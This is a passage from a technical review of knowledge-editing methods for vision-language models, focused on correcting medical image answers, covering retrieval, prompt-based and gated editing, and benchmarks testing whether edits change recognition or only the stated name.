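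The main attraction of GRACE and BalancEdit is easy removal. Both papers point out that deleting an entry undoes an edit without changing the model. This is simplest when each correction has its own entry. If two GRACE edits share an entry, deleting it removes both. If a wrong correction caused GRACE to shrink a neighbouring entry's radius, deleting the wrong correction's entry doesn't restore the old radius. Weight edits have a similar problem, because later edits were calculated with the earlier ones in place.

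**Audit** is easier when a system can record which entry changed an answer. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an edit changes "Baptist church" to "Catholic church". When the edited model mislabelled another picture, the nearest key showed that the picture closely resembled the edited one. Comparing the old and new grids after a weight edit shows that something changed, but not which correction affected a particular answer. WISE can record that it used the shared copy, but not which edit was responsible. A key is only a long list of numbers, so a hospital would also need to keep the original X-ray, the question and the reason for the correction with it.

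These records make it easier to spot a gate that wrongly opens than one that wrongly stays closed. When a gate stays closed on a patient with fluid, the model gives its old wrong answer, and the record looks the same as it would for a patient to whom the correction doesn't apply.

A gated edit changes the model's answer only when its gate opens, so a hospital that has already checked the original model can concentrate on inputs that open the gate. A weight edit could slightly alter any answer, so the hospital can't narrow its checks in this way. But each additional gated edit adds another chance of a false match. When Guo and colleagues made 50 BalancEdit corrections to MiniGPT-4 in a row, the model kept 46.3% of its original answers on lookalike inputs, compared with 54.4% when they made each edit separately.

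A gate can open for the right patient and still lead to a wrong answer. If someone asks "Is this X-ray normal?" about the corrected image, BalancEdit's gate may well open, because the image dominates the average that the gate compares with the key. The copy behind the gate learned to answer "Yes" about that image, but the right answer to this question is "No".

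## Supplying the fact by retrieval or in the prompt

Gated edits such as BalancEdit store a correction as numbers that act inside the network. A system can instead store the correction as text, retrieve it when a similar question arrives, and add it to the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Writing the correction into the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a fact or a task from examples placed before the question. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this ability in an editing method called IKE. The method puts the new fact before the question, but a bare statement doesn't show the model which questions the fact should affect. IKE therefore adds demonstrations, which are worked examples about other facts. In "copy" examples, the answer repeats a new fact in response to a direct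 question. In "update" examples, the answer applies the new fact to a reworded question. In "retain" examples, the question is about something else, so the answer doesn't use the new fact.

IKE chooses demonstrations by searching a training collection for facts worded like the new one. The prompt contains the demonstrations, the new fact and the user's question, in that order.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, extended this format to images. Their method, VICE, puts a short written summary of the relevant image before each new fact. It uses five kinds of demonstration. For a fact about fluid around a lung, they could look like this:

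| Type | Question in the demonstration | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The same X-ray and the same question | The new answer |
| Text update | The same X-ray, with the question reworded | The new answer |
| Image update | Another X-ray with fluid, and the same question | The new answer |
| Text retain | An unrelated question without an image | Its usual answer |
| Image retain | An unrelated image with its own question | Its usual answer |

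Unlike IKE, VICE also has a gate that compares the new image and question with the stored ones and adds the correction to the prompt only if their similarity passes a threshold. After a single edit on MMEdit's question-answering test, LLaVA-v1.5 gave the new answer for 97.6% of related images and kept all its answers to unrelated questions. A prompt without a gate is more likely to alter unrelated answers. When Wen and colleagues tried one on medical models, it changed roughly a fifth of them.

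Two features of VICE would need attention in a hospital. First, its "retain" examples are unrelated to the edit. A healthy patient's X-ray with the same question would teach the model more about when not to apply the edit. Second, VICE can use the uncorrected model to write the image summary, and a model that missed the fluid may well leave it out of the summary too.

### SERAC and its second model

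SERAC stores corrections in words as well, but gives them to a different model. Mitchell and colleagues built it from three parts: a memory of edits, a scope classifier and a small "counterfactual" model. For the X-ray, it would work as follows:

1. The memory saves the question with its corrected answer. Nothing else changes.
2. When a new question arrives, the classifier estimates the probability that it falls within the scope of each stored correction. The highest of these probabilities is β, and the correction it belongs to is e*.
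3. If β is below 0.5, the original model answers as usual. Otherwise the counterfactual model, h, reads the correction and the new question, and answers instead:

answer = f(x) if β < 0.5

answer = h(e*, x) if β ≥ 0.5

Developers train the two added parts separately. The classifier learns from edit-question pairs labelled as in scope or out of scope. The counterfactual model learns to answer in-scope questions correctly when given the edit. Since neither part uses the original model's weights, the same editor can serve several models.

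The drawback is that the original model does not contribute to the answer once the classifier sends a question to the smaller model. A hospital may have chosen a 34-billion-parameter medical model for its skill with X-rays, yet a much smaller model would answer every question about fluid that the classifier matched to the correction. If the smaller model could not read images, it would have to answer "Yes" or "No" without using the new patient's X-ray.

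### Retrieval from a store of documents

Ordinary retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), uses documents that were not written as corrections, such as guidelines and textbooks. Suppose a doctor shows the model a CT scan and asks for the stage of the lung cancer. The system has already divided its documents into passages and computed an embedding for each. It computes an embedding for the scan and question, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings, and adds them to the prompt. If the search works, one of those passages is the ninth edition's staging table.

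Supplying a fact by retrieval or in the prompt suits relational facts, which guidelines already contain as text. It is less suited to a mistake about one image, such as a faint shadow the model missed on a particular X-ray, because textbooks don't contain corrections for individual images.

Changing a fact in such a store is also difficult. A hospital that adds the ninth edition may still have dozens of documents that use the eighth, and the search may return any of them. *MemLLM* (2024), which gives a language model a memory it can write to, leaves ordinary retrieval out of its editing comparison because, according to the paper, altering every passage that mentions a fact is impractical.

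### Finding the right entry from a picture

Retrieval, like ROME, has trouble with images because the question may not name its subject. If someone asks "How should doctors treat this?", the system must work out from the scan what to look up.

Seong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *MemEIC*, measured how much the image matters for the search. They stored corrections as images with questions and answers, then ranked them for each new input by an equal mix of two similarities:

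score = ½ cos(new image, stored image) + ½ cos(new question, stored question)

The table compares this with searching by question alone and with SERAC, which also searches by text. The tests used LLaVA-1.5 and edits from VLKEB, Huang and colleagues' benchmark of photographs.

| Search | Edited questions | New wordings | New images | Answers about other images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC, by question | 75.0% | 45.2% | 75.3% | 1.9% |
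| By question alone | 48.0% | 50.7% | 48.2% | 4.0% |
| By question and image | 96.5% | 93.4% | 79.9% | 57.1% |

Adding the image doubled the success rate on the edited questions, but the model changed more than 40% of its answers about other images.

Medical images would make the search harder. Suppose the store holds two corrections. One is "Yes" for a patient with fluid, with the question "Is there fluid around the left lung?" The other is "No" for a healthy patient, with the question "Is a left pleural effusion present?" A new patient with fluid arrives, and the doctor happens to use the second wording. With invented but plausible similarities, the scores are:

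fluid entry: ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.85

healthy entry: ½ × 0.85 + ½ × 1.00 = 0.925

The system retrieves the healthy patient's correction, even though the new X-ray looks more like the other X-ray. Chest X-rays all look similar, so small differences in wording can outweigh the finding. Giving the image more weight would help in this case, but only if the embedding captures the fluid.

Whether it is better to search by text or by image also depends on the question. Jiang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge*, built the MMEVOKE benchmark from 9,422 news stories and encyclopedia entries that appeared from 2024 onwards. On news questions, LLaVA-1.5 answered 37.3% correctly with text search and 19.3% with image search. On questions about new products, people and other entities, it answered 9.5% correctly with text search and 31.8% with image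 search. A medical system has to handle both kinds of question, since a guideline change resembles news and an unfamiliar finding resembles a new entity.

### MedREK and the crowding of medical facts

Medical facts are easy to confuse even without images. In an example from *MedREK* (Xia, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an existing retrieval editor, RECIPE, was given a question about which drug interacts with Clofedanol. It returned a stored fact about Camostat, a different drug, because the questions about the two drugs have almost the same wording. In the largest batch of facts the paper measured, 51% had a key with a cosine similarity above 0.6 to at least one other key.

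The MedREK method handles only text. It turns each fact into a key for finding it and a prompt for applying it.

The key represents the subject and the relation, such as "multiple carboxylase deficiency" and "treatment". It leaves out the answer because a user's question won't contain it, so including it would make the match worse. RoBERTa, a standard language encoder, converts the words into numbers, and a small network converts those into the key. The same small network processes incoming questions, and training pulls each question towards its own key and away from the others.

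MedREK's prompt consists of a few embeddings rather than words. A second network reads the complete fact, including the answer, and produces these embeddings, which go before the question's own embeddings. MedREK uses three on one benchmark and eight on another.

Instead of a fixed threshold, MedREK learns a reference point, called a prototype. It applies the best-matching fact only if the question is closer to that fact's key than to the prototype:

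apply the fact if z(question) · z(key) > z(question) · z(prototype)

Xia and colleagues also built a benchmark, MedVersa, from medical exam questions. The older medical benchmark, MedCF, drew about 72% of its questions from pharmacology and sometimes used the same question to test both an edit and its side effects. MedVersa covers 20 subjects, though only 0.8% of it is radiology. Its edits are counterfactual. One changes the treatment for multiple carboxylase deficiency from biotin, the correct answer, to thiamine. The matching locality question, which tests for side effects, is also from paediatrics but is about the age at which infants begin purposeful movement.

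They tested single edits and batches of up to 100 edits made together. These are the results for Meditron-7B, a medical language model, in the October 2025 version of the paper:

| Method | Edited questions, 1 edit / 100 edits | New wordings, 1 / 100 | Unrelated answers kept, 1 / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 27.1% / 26.1% | 28.7% / 26.3% | 94.2% / 61.4% |
| MEMIT | 70.0% / 70.3% | 46.8% / 49.2% | 99.4% / 89.7% |
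| MedLaSA | 74.3% / not tested | 71.6% / not tested | 87.0% / not tested |
| RECIPE | 57.9% / 57.9% | 57.4% / 57.4% | 99.0% / 84.2% |
| MedREK | 74.5% / 74.5% | 70.5% / 70.5% | 100% / 99.5% |

MedLaSA, an earlier medical method based on adapters, can make only one edit at a time. It did slightly better than MedREK on reworded questions but changed far more unrelated answers. MedREK's clearest advantage is that 100 edits hardly changed unrelated answers. On a second model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, MedREK preserved 99.1% of unrelated answers after 100 edits but gave the new answer to only 69.5% of the edited questions.

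MedREK also stored facts faster, taking about 0.01 seconds per fact, compared with 3.3 for MEND and 18.2 for MEMIT. However, its networks need training beforehand.

MedREK succeeds on only about three-quarters of the edited questions, and most of the failures occur after it has retrieved the right entry. In a test of 100 edits on a cleaned version of MedCF, it found the right entry for 99.7% of the edited questions, but Meditron gave the new answer to only 78.0% of them. Better retrieval does explain much of MedREK's improvement over RECIPE, which retrieved a stored fact for more than half of the unrelated questions in the categories measured, compared with 5% to 7% for MedREK.

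In an image version of MedREK, the model would have to identify the disease before searching, because the keys depend on the subject.

### Retrieval compared with training

MMEVOKE allows a direct comparison between looking facts up and training them into the weights. Jiang and colleagues chose two models from 2023, whose training data could not have included the facts, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected words.

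| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| LoRA | 15.2% | 7.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Retrieval by question | 24.1% | 21.8% |
| Retrieval by image | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| Retrieval by both | 40.7% | 32.8% |
| The right text supplied directly | 56.1% | 49.0% |

The best retrieval method answered more than twice as many questions as the best training method. Training also damaged the models' other abilities, whereas retrieval does not change the weights. LLaVA-1.5's score for following instructions fell by 62% after full fine-tuning and by 55% after LoRA.

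The comparison puts training at some disadvantage. Jiang and colleagues trained on thousands of facts at once and did not include dedicated editors such as MEND in these tests. When they mixed some of LLaVA's old training data into the LoRA training, the average loss across all abilities shrank from 26% to 7%. Adding paraphrases of the facts helped the model learn them. The facts were also new to the models, so the benchmark provides little evidence about replacing what a model has already learned.

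The last row of the table is the most discouraging for retrieval, because LLaVA-1.5 missed 44% of the questions even with the right text in the prompt. Stronger models did better, with GPT-4.1 answering 75.0% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.2%. Some answers marked wrong may be correct but worded differently, since the scoring requires the expected phrase.

### When an answer needs two corrections

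A question about a scan may depend on two separate corrections. Suppose a model misreads the lymph nodes on a CT scan of a small lung cancer and also uses the outdated eighth-edition staging rules. One edit teaches it that this scan shows N2a disease, and another that a T1 tumour with N2a nodes is stage IIB. Answering "What stage is the cancer in this scan?" correctly requires both edits.

Seong and colleagues built a benchmark of questions like this about people instead of diseases. One edit changes the name for the person in a photograph from Boris Johnson to Donald Trump. The next changes Trump from the 45th president to the 47th. They then ask the model what position the person in the photo recently assumed.

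MemEIC first uses GPT-4o to split the question into a part about the image and a part about the fact. It searches a memory of image corrections using the first part and retrieves "Donald Trump". It puts that name into the second part and searches a separate memory of text corrections. It then adds the results of both searches to the prompt.

Even when the researchers put the right entries in the prompt every time, LLaVA-1.5 answered only 64.9% of the combined questions correctly. They therefore also train the corrections into the model, using one LoRA adapter for image edits and another for text edits. When a question needs both adapters, a third set of added weights, which they call a connector, changes the attention part of the network.

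| Set-up, with the right entries always supplied | Immediately after the edits | After 100 further edits |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and two adapters | 78.2% | 63.4% |
| Retrieval, two adapters and the connector | 99.2% | 97.0% |

When MemEIC had to find the entries itself, it averaged 80.6%, compared with 62.1% for LoRA, the best of the older methods. The search therefore remains a large source of error. Medical questions are also harder to split. A question about the job of a man in a photo can be split into who he is and what he does, but the size of a tumour, the number of affected node stations and the resulting stage don't divide into one name and one fact.

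### Whether retrieval counts as editing

Researchers disagree about whether supplying a fact by retrieval or in the prompt counts as knowledge editing. Xu and colleagues define an edit as a change in the model's parameters from θ to θ′, which would exclude IKE and SERAC. Wen and colleagues left retrieval methods out of MultiMedEdit because they "rely on external sources rather than modifying internal representations". On this view, a model given the ninth edition in its prompt has not been edited, because its parameters still encode only the eighth.

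Others judge an edit by its effect on the model's output. Xia and colleagues count retrieval as one of three families of editing because it changes what the model answers. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) calls an edit successful if the output changes from the old answer to the new one. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "post-edited model" although all parameters stay frozen.

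One way to test these views is to give the model a prompt that contradicts its training. The prompt says that a T1 tumour with N2a nodes is stage IIB, while the weights still favour the old answer, IIIA. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration*, show what the added text does inside the attention part of a layer:

attention output = α × (result from the original input) + (1 − α) × (result from the added text)

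The added text changes the model's internal state only for that one answer. The stored knowledge continues to act on that state in the feed-forward part of the layer, so the model can still give the old answer. Mitchell and colleagues note that predictions don't always change to match a prompt, and Seong and colleagues describe models that rely on outdated knowledge when it conflicts with the prompt. MedREK's failures after a successful search could have the same cause, though a weak prompt would produce the same score.

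This counts against calling retrieval an edit of the model's knowledge, but weight edits don't fully pass the test either. In the experiment by Hase and colleagues, a small model learned every new fact but almost never changed the answers that depended on those facts. Traces of the old knowledge can remain after either kind of correction.

Removing the store separates the methods more clearly. If a hospital deletes the documents or the memory of edits, the old answers return at once, because the model never changed. A merged LoRA edit or a ROME edit would remain, and any copy of the weights would include it. But this test also groups GRACE with retrieval, since deleting its codebook restores the original model, and Wen and colleagues accept GRACE as editing. They also tested a correction in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Their boundary is therefore hard to defend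 on the basis of either removal or parameter changes. MemEIC falls on both sides, because deleting its memories would leave its trained adapters in place.

Retrieval edits the system that contains a model and leaves the model itself unchanged. This may not matter to a doctor who asks about a scan, as long as the answer is right. It matters a great deal to anyone who copies the model to another hospital without its retrieval store, because the copy will lack the added facts. It matters as much to anyone who updates the store, because earlier checks of the system may no longer apply.

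### Access to the weights

Many users need a method that works without access to the model's weights. Zheng and colleagues point out that companies increasingly offer models as a service, so customers only send questions and receive answers. Unless the provider also offers fine-tuning, these customers can change only what they send to the model and what they do with its answer.

| Method | Access it needs |
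|---|---|
| IKE, VICE, document retrieval | The prompt |
| SERAC | The questions, with the option of answering some elsewhere |
| MedREK | The embeddings that enter the language model |
| GRACE, BalancEdit, WISE | The layers inside the model |
| Fine-tuning, MEND, ROME | The weights |

MedREK is a retrieval method, but it needs more access to the model than a text box provides, because its prompts are lists of numbers. Jiang and colleagues could test GPT-4.1 and Gemini only by supplying text or letting the models search the web. With web search, GPT-4.1 scored 39.6% on MMEVOKE, a little over half its score when given the right text.

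A provider can replace its model at any time, but a hospital that keeps its corrections in writing can reuse them with the new model. The hospital would have to test them again, since the new model may no longer make the old mistakes and may respond differently to the same prompt.

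## Whether an edit changes what the model sees or only what it says

An edited model may name an image correctly because it now recognises what the image shows, or because it still recognises the same wrong thing and has learned to call it something else. Reliability and generality can be equally high in both cases. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues released EC-Bench, a benchmark intended to distinguish the two. Their results mostly suggest that edited models learn the new name without changing what they recognise.

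### Testing the old name, the new name and the link between them

EC-Bench has 1,545 counterfactual edits, which Wu and colleagues took from VLKEB's collection of people, films, places and other named things. In one of them, an image of Belgium's flag has to become, for the model, an image of Japan's. Three tests follow the edit:

| Test | Image | Question | Answer that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
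| Old binding | Belgium's flag | Is this country in (A) Europe or (B) Asia? | A |
| New binding | Belgium's flag | What is the capital of this country? | Tokyo |
| Name confusion | None | What country's flag is Belgium? | Japan |

A good edit should lower the first score, raise the second and leave the third unchanged. The last question is worded oddly because a language model wrote it by replacing the image in the original edit question with the old name. Others read better, such as "Who is the actor Jack Webb?"

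Wu and colleagues edited four general-purpose models with six methods. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5:

| Method | Edited question | Old binding | New binding | Name confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 32.4% | 92.2% | 40.4% | 26.1% |
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 99.4% | 72.3% | 33.7% | 99.1% |
| MEND | 99.0% | 92.1% | 38.8% | 97.2% |
| Knowledge Editor | 99.2% | 92.7% | 38.1% | 96.1% |
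| SERAC | 99.6% | 92.2% | 48.1% | 75.4% |
| IKE | 100% | 45.4% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning, projector | 99.9% | 51.2% | 54.6% | 26.1% |

After fine-tuning of its last language layer, LLaVA almost always gave the new name for the edited image. It also gave the new name almost every time it was asked about the old name without an image. On the other three models, every method that didn't edit the visual side also produced high confusion scores, between 53.6% and 98.0%.

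The scoring probably explains most of the unedited model's 26.1%, since it would be very strange for a model to confuse Belgium with Japan that often. EC-Bench feeds the model the expected answer one token at a time and counts the share of tokens it predicts correctly. When the question is "What Irish county is County Tipperary?" and the expected answer is "County Waterford", a model can earn credit for the word "County" without confusing anything. The rise from 26.1% to 99.1% is therefore more informative than either number alone.

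### Why the old recognition seems to survive

Wu and colleagues infer that most edits don't change recognition. On their account, the model still identifies the flag as Belgium's, but the edit has added a false link from Belgium to Japan. To answer the edited question, the model goes from the flag to Belgium and then to "Japan". For the text-only question, it starts at Belgium and follows the same link. For a question about the continent, it goes from the flag to Belgium to Europe without using the false link, which would explain why MEND didn't change the old-binding score.

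The position of the edits supports the first half of this account. Fine-tuning changed only the last of LLaVA's 32 language layers, and MEND changed only the last three. Given the same image and question, the earlier layers therefore compute the same thing as before the edit, including any recognition of Belgium's flag, at least until the model has produced the first word of its answer.

The second half is less secure. Fine-tuning damaged LLaVA widely, preserving only 59.3% of its answers to unrelated text questions and 24.3% of its answers about similar images. A model this damaged might answer "Japan" to any question about a flag. EC-Bench has no text-only question about a third country, such as France, to show whether the confusion is specific to Belgium. MEND provides better evidence of a specific link, because it preserved 81.4% of the unrelated text answers and 86.8% of the answers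 about similar images but confused the names almost as often as fine-tuning did.

In the old-binding test, option A is always the old answer, so a model that chose "A" every time would score 100%. A model that no longer followed the instruction to answer with a letter would score zero, even if it still recognised the flag. A fall in this score is therefore weak evidence that an edit has removed the old binding.

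SERAC and IKE don't change the original model's weights, so they can't change how it recognises an image. Both still produced confusion, presumably because they applied the stored correction to text questions that merely mentioned the old name. IKE had the best new-binding score, perhaps because it writes the new name into the prompt, where the model can use it like any other word.

### The same failure with a disease

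None of the studies in this section tested diseases, so this example of the same failure in a medical model is hypothetical. Suppose the model labels a chest X-ray "tuberculosis", but the patient has sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can look similar. An edit corrects the label.

| Question | Image | Answer after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What disease is this? | The edited X-ray | Sarcoidosis | Sarcoidosis |
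| Do antibiotics cure this disease? | The edited X-ray | Yes | No |
| What does "TB" stand for? | None | Sarcoidosis | Tuberculosis |

A test of reliability would include only the first row. The second row is dangerous for this patient because the model still recommends treatment for the disease it originally identified. The third affects other people. Doctors often treat sarcoidosis with steroids, which can make an untreated infection worse, so a model that confused the two diseases could give harmful advice about tuberculosis. But EC-Bench's confusion questions cover only names and identities, so its results don't show whether the confusion would affect treatment advice.

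The comparison is also imperfect because EC-Bench replaces correct names with wrong ones, so the image still contains everything that made the model answer "Belgium". In the X-ray example, the edit corrects a mistake. Changing what the model recognises might be easier when the image supports the new answer.

### When the model recognises the image

Wu and colleagues explain the confusion by dividing the model's work into two stages. Early layers of the language model first combine the image tokens into a representation of what the image shows, and later layers then recall facts about it. An edit to the late layers takes effect after recognition, so it can disturb recall but can't repair a wrong binding.

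They cite *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025), which supports the two stages but not where those stages occur in LLaVA. It compared vision-language models with the language models inside them. The vision-language model was given a picture of, for example, the Perito Moreno glacier and had to say which country the glacier was in. The language model got the same question with the glacier's name in place of the picture. The comparison left out pictures whose subject the vision-language model couldn't name, so any difference had to come from recalling the fact.

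| Model | Correct when named in text | Correct when shown in an image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% |

Eleven of the 14 models they tested did worse with the image. Two other teams found the same gap. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about people and things it could identify. It answered 45.3% of the questions correctly when the question named the person or thing, but 27.6% when an image showed them. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues report in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* that relying on an image halves a model's ability to recall facts.

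To find out when recognition happens, Venhoff and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict what is pictured from the model's embeddings at each layer. They used 2,500 photographs of 50 kinds of thing. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply only in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, they did well from the start. The probes used the embeddings of the question's words, so a poor early score could also mean that the image tokens already contained the identity but the model hadn't yet transferred it to the question's tokens.

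To test whether LLaVA still relied on the image tokens at a given layer, Cohen and colleagues ran it on two pictures and copied the image-token embeddings at that layer from the first run into the second. If the model then named the subject of the first picture, it was still taking the identity from those tokens. Copying the embeddings changed the answer until about layer 20 of 32 and made little difference after that, evidently because the model had already moved the information it needed into later tokens.

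This timing causes trouble because a language model recalls many facts about a named thing in fairly early feed-forward layers, as it processes the name. By the time LLaVA has identified what a picture shows, processing has passed those layers, and information only moves forward through the network. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) proposes a similar explanation for errors on text questions that need two steps. In that study, copying a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one often recovered the right answer.

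Venhoff and colleagues tried a more direct repair. They took questions that three LLaVA models got wrong but their language models got right, and copied the language models' early feed-forward outputs for the written name into the LLaVA models. This closed 35% of the gap on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. The early layers are therefore part of the explanation, but most of the gap remained.

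For LLaVA, then, an edit has to change what the model recognises, and the new recognition has to occur early enough for the model to recall the associated facts. An edit that fully changes what the model recognises could still score badly on EC-Bench's new-binding test if the recognition comes too late.

It is not known how far this applies to medical models. LLaVA-Med has the same basic design as LLaVA and was trained on far less image data than Qwen2.5-VL, so late recognition seems likely. BioMed-Qwen2-VL may be less affected, since Cohen and colleagues found a gap of only 4.3 percentage points in the general-purpose Qwen2-VL.

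### Early, late and visual-side edits

If late edits cause the confusion, earlier ones should cause less. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA at one layer after another and found that confusion stayed fairly low in the first few layers, rose quickly in the middle and approached 100% near the end. They then compared three locations in more detail:

| Edit to LLaVA | Edited question | Old binding | New binding | Name confusion | Answers about similar images kept |
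|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, early | 99.5% | 68.8% | 53.4% | 45.1% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning, late | 99.4% | 72.3% | 33.7% | 99.1% | 24.3% |
| Fine-tuning, projector | 99.9% | 51.2% | 54.6% | 26.1% | 18.8% |
| MEND, early | 98.6% | 92.6% | 43.9% | 59.7% | 97.2% |
| MEND, late | 99.0% | 92.1% | 38.8% | 97.2% | 86.8% |
| MEND, projector | 70.7% | 87.6% | 54.3% | 26.1% | 48.1% |

"Early" means layer 5 in the fine-tuning row and layers 15 to 17, about halfway through the language model, in the MEND row. Layers 15 to 17 are too late to count as early in most accounts of factual recall, but LLaVA may still be recognising the image at that point.

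Editing an earlier layer clearly reduced confusion but hardly affected the old binding. On MiniGPT-4, fine-tuning an early layer even left the old-binding score higher than fine-tuning the last layer did (76.2% compared with 51.0%), and the edit succeeded less often. Wu and colleagues accept that editing earlier layers helps much less with the two binding tests than with confusion.

Confusion stayed at 26.1% after the projector was edited. It is measured with text-only questions, which bypass the projector, so the edit could not have changed it. For the same reason, the other models' confusion scores stayed the same to the decimal after fine-tuning on the visual side. The unchanged score is therefore no evidence that editing the projector is the best solution, or that the model now recognises the image correctly.

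The binding tests are more relevant here. Fine-tuning the projector lowered LLaVA's old-binding score to 51.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and raised its new-binding score by 14 points. This edit may have changed what the model recognises, but the model kept only 18.8% of its answers about similar images. A similar change to a chest X-ray model might correct the reading of one patient's X-ray and alter the reading of most others. The new-binding score also rose by 8.5 points for mPLUG-Owl2, but it barely changed for MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL.

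### Edited models that neglect the image

If an edited model gives the new answer whatever the image shows, that is another sign that the edit changed only the answer. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) describe an edit that teaches a model that a boy in a photograph is wearing black shoes. When they ask a similar question with an image of a boy in yellow shoes, or with no image at all, the edited model still answers "black". They call this transient blindness.

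Ordinary locality tests miss edits that change the model's answer without changing how it processes the image, because they pair an unrelated question with an unrelated image. Han and colleagues built De-VQA, a test that pairs the edited question with other images or no image, and the edited image with other questions. The model passes if it gives any answer other than the edited one.

Han and colleagues' remedy changes how MEND's second network learns to make edits. MEND already penalizes changes to unrelated answers, and they added an equally weighted penalty for changes to answers on three kinds of closely related input: the edited question with a random image, the edited question without an image, and a similar question with its own image.

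The table gives results for MiniGPT-4 on MMEdit's question-answering data. The first five rows show how often the model avoided the edited answer, and the last row shows ordinary image locality.

| Question | Image | MEND | MEND with the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question | From a similar question | 1.0% | 52.0% |
| Edited question | Random | 3.0% | 62.0% |
| Edited question | None | 8.5% | 76.0% |
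| Similar question | Edited image | 2.5% | 64.5% |
| Similar question | Its own image | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| Unrelated question | Its own image | 88.7% | 69.0% |

With MEND alone, the edited question produced the edited answer 97% of the time when the image was random. The added penalty helped a great deal and hardly affected the success of the edit, which was 99.4% with the penalty and 99.7% without it. Han and colleagues report that locality improved by an average of 17% across models and datasets. The last row suggests that the penalty also has a drawback, although the paper gives a different figure, 89.0%, in another table.

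MEND behaved differently on VLKEB's questions. After a MEND edit, MiniGPT-4 never gave the edited answer without an image, but gave it about 95% of the time with a random image. The edited answer depended on whether there was an image but hardly at all on what the image showed, a problem that a test without images would have missed.

Han and colleagues also traced which tokens most influenced the answer. After a MEND edit to the last three layers, image tokens contributed much less in those layers. In one comparison on MiniGPT-4, the edit changed the model's outputs at the text tokens about 47 times as much as those at the image tokens. With the added penalty, the ratio was about 4.5. "Blindness" is a slightly misleading name, since the edit leaves the vision encoder and most of the language model untouched. The image information is still there, but the edited layers give it less weight.

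De-VQA is fairly easy to pass in one respect, because it accepts any answer except the edited one, even a wrong one. An edit that failed altogether would therefore pass every test. This matters for edits to the visual module, which scored well with random images but, according to Han and colleagues, lowered edit success and generality by more than 20%. These edits scored perfectly without an image for the same reason that the confusion scores in EC-Bench did not change.

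In radiology, transient blindness could make an edited model answer "Yes" to "Is there fluid around the left lung?" for every patient. De-VQA's scoring would need some changes to work for this question, because "Yes" is the right answer for some patients. The test would need X-rays that radiologists had confirmed show no fluid there.

### Learning a name without connecting it to known facts

EC-Bench and the VLKEB half of De-VQA use false edits, and true corrections might do better. CulturalBind, the benchmark that Nikandrou and colleagues released in October 2026, tests this because its edits install only correct names, such as "nadaswaram". After each edit, the researchers showed the model the edited image and asked for background knowledge, such as where people usually play "this wind instrument" at weddings. They also named the thing without showing an image and asked what it looks like.

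Most methods got the model to give the new name in well over 90% of cases, but correct answers to the follow-up questions ranged from 7% to 28% across all methods and models. The scores were low partly because the models lacked some of the background knowledge before editing. Even when a question gave the name in words, the unedited 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL answered only 32.4% of the background questions correctly across the full benchmark, so a perfect edit would not have brought its score near 100%.

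A comparison of individual answers before and after editing avoids this difficulty. In a sample of background questions about the edited image, the edits to Qwen3-VL (4B) had these effects:

| Effect of the edit | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 23 |
| Right answer became wrong | 29 |
| No change | 396 |

Learning a thing's name had almost no effect on the model's answers about it. The larger Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 showed small net gains, but most of their answers also stayed the same.

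Nikandrou and colleagues suggest late recognition as a possible cause, since most of their methods edit the second half of the language model. But editing the connecting module, which comes before the language model, improved answers about the image by only 2 to 5 points over editing the last layer. Late recognition also can't explain the text-only failures, where the model doesn't need to recognise anything. And Gemma 3, which Venhoff and colleagues found to recognise images early, did little better than Qwen3-VL. The simplest explanation may be that the edits train the model to produce a name without requiring it to connect that name to any related knowledge.

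IKE did best on background questions about the image for all three models, reaching 28.1% on Gemma 3, but it preserved only 23% to 32% of the models' unrelated answers. It also had the best new-binding score on LLaVA in EC-Bench.

Earlier edits also became less reliable as later ones accumulated. After 250 consecutive edits to the connecting module, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gave the right name for 53.6% of the most recent quarter of edits and 8.8% of the earliest quarter.

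### From edited text to generated images

An edit can also fail to carry over in the opposite direction, from text to images. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, using models that can produce both. They edited a fact in text, such as that apples are blue, and then asked the model to draw an apple without mentioning a colour. Their benchmark, UniKE, has 2,971 such edits, and another model checks whether each image shows the new fact. The test is a useful check on whether an edited fact is available to the whole model, but it has no equivalent for medical vision-language models that answer only in text.

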